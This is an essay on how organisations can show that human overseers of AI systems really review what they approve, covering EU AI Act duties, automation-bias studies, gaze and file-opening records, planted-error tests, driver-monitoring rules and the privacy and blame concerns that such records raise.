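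The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart is not enough evidence of oversight. It suggests a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A deployer could have all of these without knowing whether the reviewer reads anything.

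*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It proposes that they also record when authority passes between person and system, what happens at each oversight checkpoint and who owns the final decision. This is one interpretation of Article 12, whose text does not mention such records.

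The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that one decision rarely shows that someone over-relied on a system. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might search the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Knowing the right decision also helps, but people may disagree about what it was. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring system treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have relied on the system too much, or may have judged that a difference of one candidate does not indicate unfairness.

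EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether a person really decided also matters there. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether the decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A person's signature alone would therefore not settle whether a decision was automated.

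The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper warns against assuming that a decision is not automated just because a person supervises it. It also questions whether overseers know what to do, have suitable tools and have the authority to refuse. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser could have read every file closely and still had no real control over the result.

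### What each kind of record can show

An organisation that wants evidence of oversight could keep several kinds of record:

| Record | What it can rule out | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The approval and its time | That the action ran without permission, or that the overseer read a long document in one second | That she looked at anything |
| What the screen displayed | That the prompt gave her a cue it actually left out | That she looked at the cues it did give |
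| What she opened and for how long | That she read a file through the system without opening it | That she took in what she opened |
| Gaze | That she read small text her eyes never came near | That she understood it or used it |
| Catch rate on planted errors | That reviewers reliably catch errors like the planted ones | That any particular approval was well founded |

The simpler records can show that people did not read the evidence, as Cigna's review times did for most claims. Saving a copy of a prompt takes little effort and doesn't require monitoring anyone. The copy could show that the prompt displayed only `python3 setup.py` and gave the overseer no way to open the script.

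Few developers seem to keep even basic records. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 20 per cent said they logged or audited the agents' actions, although 63 per cent said they required approval or a warning before risky ones. More logs may exist than the 20 per cent suggests, since some tools save a history of each session automatically, but these are of little use for oversight if nobody consults them.

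Sixty-four per cent of the developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organisation therefore can't use evidence of careful code review to show that someone also checked the agent's commands. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. Approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless.

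### Why looking can disprove a check but not prove it

If the institute's records cover every way the biologist could have learned what was in `results`, and show that she used none of them, the institute can conclude that she approved the deletion without a decisive cue. This holds even if the folder turns out to have held only test files. The records will seldom be that complete, because she may remember putting her measurements there last week, or a colleague may have told her what the folder contains.

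Records showing that an overseer looked at a cue prove much less than records showing that she did not, because she may have looked without taking in the contents or letting them affect her decision. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, if an auditor had accepted an opened drug entry as proof of review, nearly half of the prescriptions that passed the audit in the tasks with wrong warnings would have been dangerous.

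People can follow bad advice even when the evidence is visible and easy to understand. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, describes an experiment by Liel and Zalmanson in which people picked which of three items was the same length as a fourth. Without advice, they were right about 98 per cent of the time. When others were given wrong advice labelled as an AI's, they followed it in about 27 per cent of tasks. Some may have copied the advice without comparing the items, which an eye tracker could have revealed. Others may have compared them carefully and still deferred to the AI, and their gaze records would have looked like evidence of a good check.

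Evidence that depends on the cue's content comes closer to proof. If the biologist refuses the deletion and writes "my measurements are in there", she has almost certainly noticed what the folder contains. An approval is harder to document this way, but the software could ask her to type the date of the oldest file before it enables the "Allow" button. She could still copy the date without thinking about what it means, or have an AI fill it in. Typing the date would also take time at every prompt, so this check would suit only rare actions that she can't undo.

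*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes making the process depend less on the overseer's vigilance. Certain steps are reserved for a person, and the software cannot continue until she has made and documented a decision. Before the agent starts work, for example, the biologist could list the folders it may delete, and the software would block any deletion outside them. The list would be evidence of a decision she made herself, and the block would protect her measurements even if she later approved an action without reading it. Lehle and Kaesmayr developed the idea for text analysis and have not tested it. A careless user could also defeat it by listing the whole project.

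### Cars that watch the driver's eyes

Carmakers already use gaze sensing on a large scale. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a distraction-warning system in newly approved car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. In broad terms, the system must warn drivers who keep their eyes on an area well away from the road, such as their lap, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres an hour, or for six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50.

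Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has set more demanding tests. It has given points to cars that detect when a driver looks away from the road once for about three seconds, or several times for shorter periods that total ten seconds within half a minute. The 2026 protocols also reward continuous tracking of the driver's eyes and head.

These systems use gaze mainly to detect inattention. A driver looking at her lap is not watching the road, so a warning makes sense. But looking at the road does not show that she would react in time. Most of the drivers who crashed in the track experiments by Victor and colleagues had kept their eyes on the road.

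The regulation also forbids the warning system to record the driver continuously or give the data to third parties, and it requires the system to delete the data immediately after processing. So although the system can warn a driver who looks away, it should leave no gaze history that could later prove she was watching.

Many cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision seem to have weak safeguards. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 such systems and judged 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings covered other safeguards as well as driver monitoring, so they do not measure the accuracy of gaze sensing alone.

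The institute also followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. As they got used to its reminders to pay attention, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each reminder ended. They had learned to satisfy the car's attention checks, which is a different skill from supervising the car.

### Objections to attention records, and some replies

#### People will dwell if it pays

If the institute rewarded the biologist for keeping each folder open for two seconds, she could do so while thinking about her article. The record would then be less useful for detecting careless approvals than before, because careless reviewers would meet the standard too.

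Targets can change how people review. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices. According to the EDPS, management set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A target for time spent looking would slow people down, but it would not give them a reason to look for errors.

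Catch rates on planted errors are harder to fake than attention records, provided the organisation also counts mistaken refusals. But reviewers could warn one another about the planted errors. It would help to keep attention records out of pay and appraisal, and use them only to find out why errors get through.

#### Gaze data can become surveillance

An eye tracker records whether the biologist read a folder name, and her eye movements may also reveal fatigue, what distracts her and possibly signs of illness. A log of opened files is less intrusive, but it still lets her employer time her work to the second.

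The AI Act limits some of these uses. It bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that labelled the biologist as bored might be illegal. The Act also lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use, so an AI tool that scored overseers by their gaze could itself require human oversight.

Organisations can reduce the intrusion by keeping less data. Software on the biologist's computer could check whether her eyes reached the folder's name before she clicked, save only a yes or no, and delete the gaze data. It could then report one total for the whole team. If the team approved 40 per cent of deletions without looking at the name, the designer would have good reason to change the prompt.

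This would not protect people much in a team of three, where colleagues could guess whose answers were whose. A total also doesn't show which approvals someone should check again. An organisation that wants to catch a bad approval before it does harm has to process individual data, at least briefly, as the cars do.

#### Fixed thresholds misjudge individuals

A minimum looking time would fail people who read quickly or already know what the folder contains. Eye trackers also work badly for some people. In the intensive-care experiment, a rule that treated missing gaze data as missing attention would have failed half of the doctors, regardless of their decisions.

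Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if most reviewers are careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approvals are careless, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 45 careless approvals and about 48 careful ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

That error rate might be acceptable if a flag only made the software ask the overseer to look again, which would take her a few seconds, but it would be unacceptable if flags were used as grounds for discipline. Comparing each person with her own usual behaviour would make allowances for fast readers, but it would also miss someone who never reads anything, because her usual behaviour is already careless.

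#### Records can shift the blame

A detailed record of one person's lapse makes it easy to blame her without looking for other causes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 per cent of developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

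The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats and recommends asking why the system and its procedures made the failure possible. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A record of her gaze would have shown her lapse clearly. But American investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers were supervising the cars, which the record would not have shown.

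One remedy is to record the overseer's working conditions as well as her actions. If she receives 60 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check, she has half the time she needs, however attentive she is. The organisation can work this out from its workload figures. It should also record how often managers reverse refusals or penalise overseers for them, because an overseer who expects a reprimand may approve an action she knows is wrong.

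Attention records could affect who is legally responsible. Mayrhofer explains that, under German law, organisations must carefully select, instruct and supervise the people who work for them, and coordinate how those people work with AI systems. They must do what is possible and reasonable, but they don't have to prevent every harm. Evidence that an employer allowed ten seconds for a check that needs two minutes could therefore count against the employer as well as, or instead of, the person who approved the action.

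#### Testing the arrangement instead of the person

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine the time, training and interfaces overseers have, how much they depend on the system, and whether the organisation lets them challenge it. It cites VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like any approval rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully the officers considered each case. An auditor could find out more by giving officers realistic practice cases, some with wrong recommendations.

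Such a test doesn't have to identify individuals. Suppose 20 reviewers anonymously judge ten planted errors each and catch 60 per cent overall. With 200 answers, the estimate for the team is accurate to within about seven percentage points. An estimate for one reviewer, based on ten answers, would be accurate only to within about 30 points, which is a poor basis for judging her. The organisation could then change the prompt, the workload or the training and repeat the test with new errors to see whether the team catches more.
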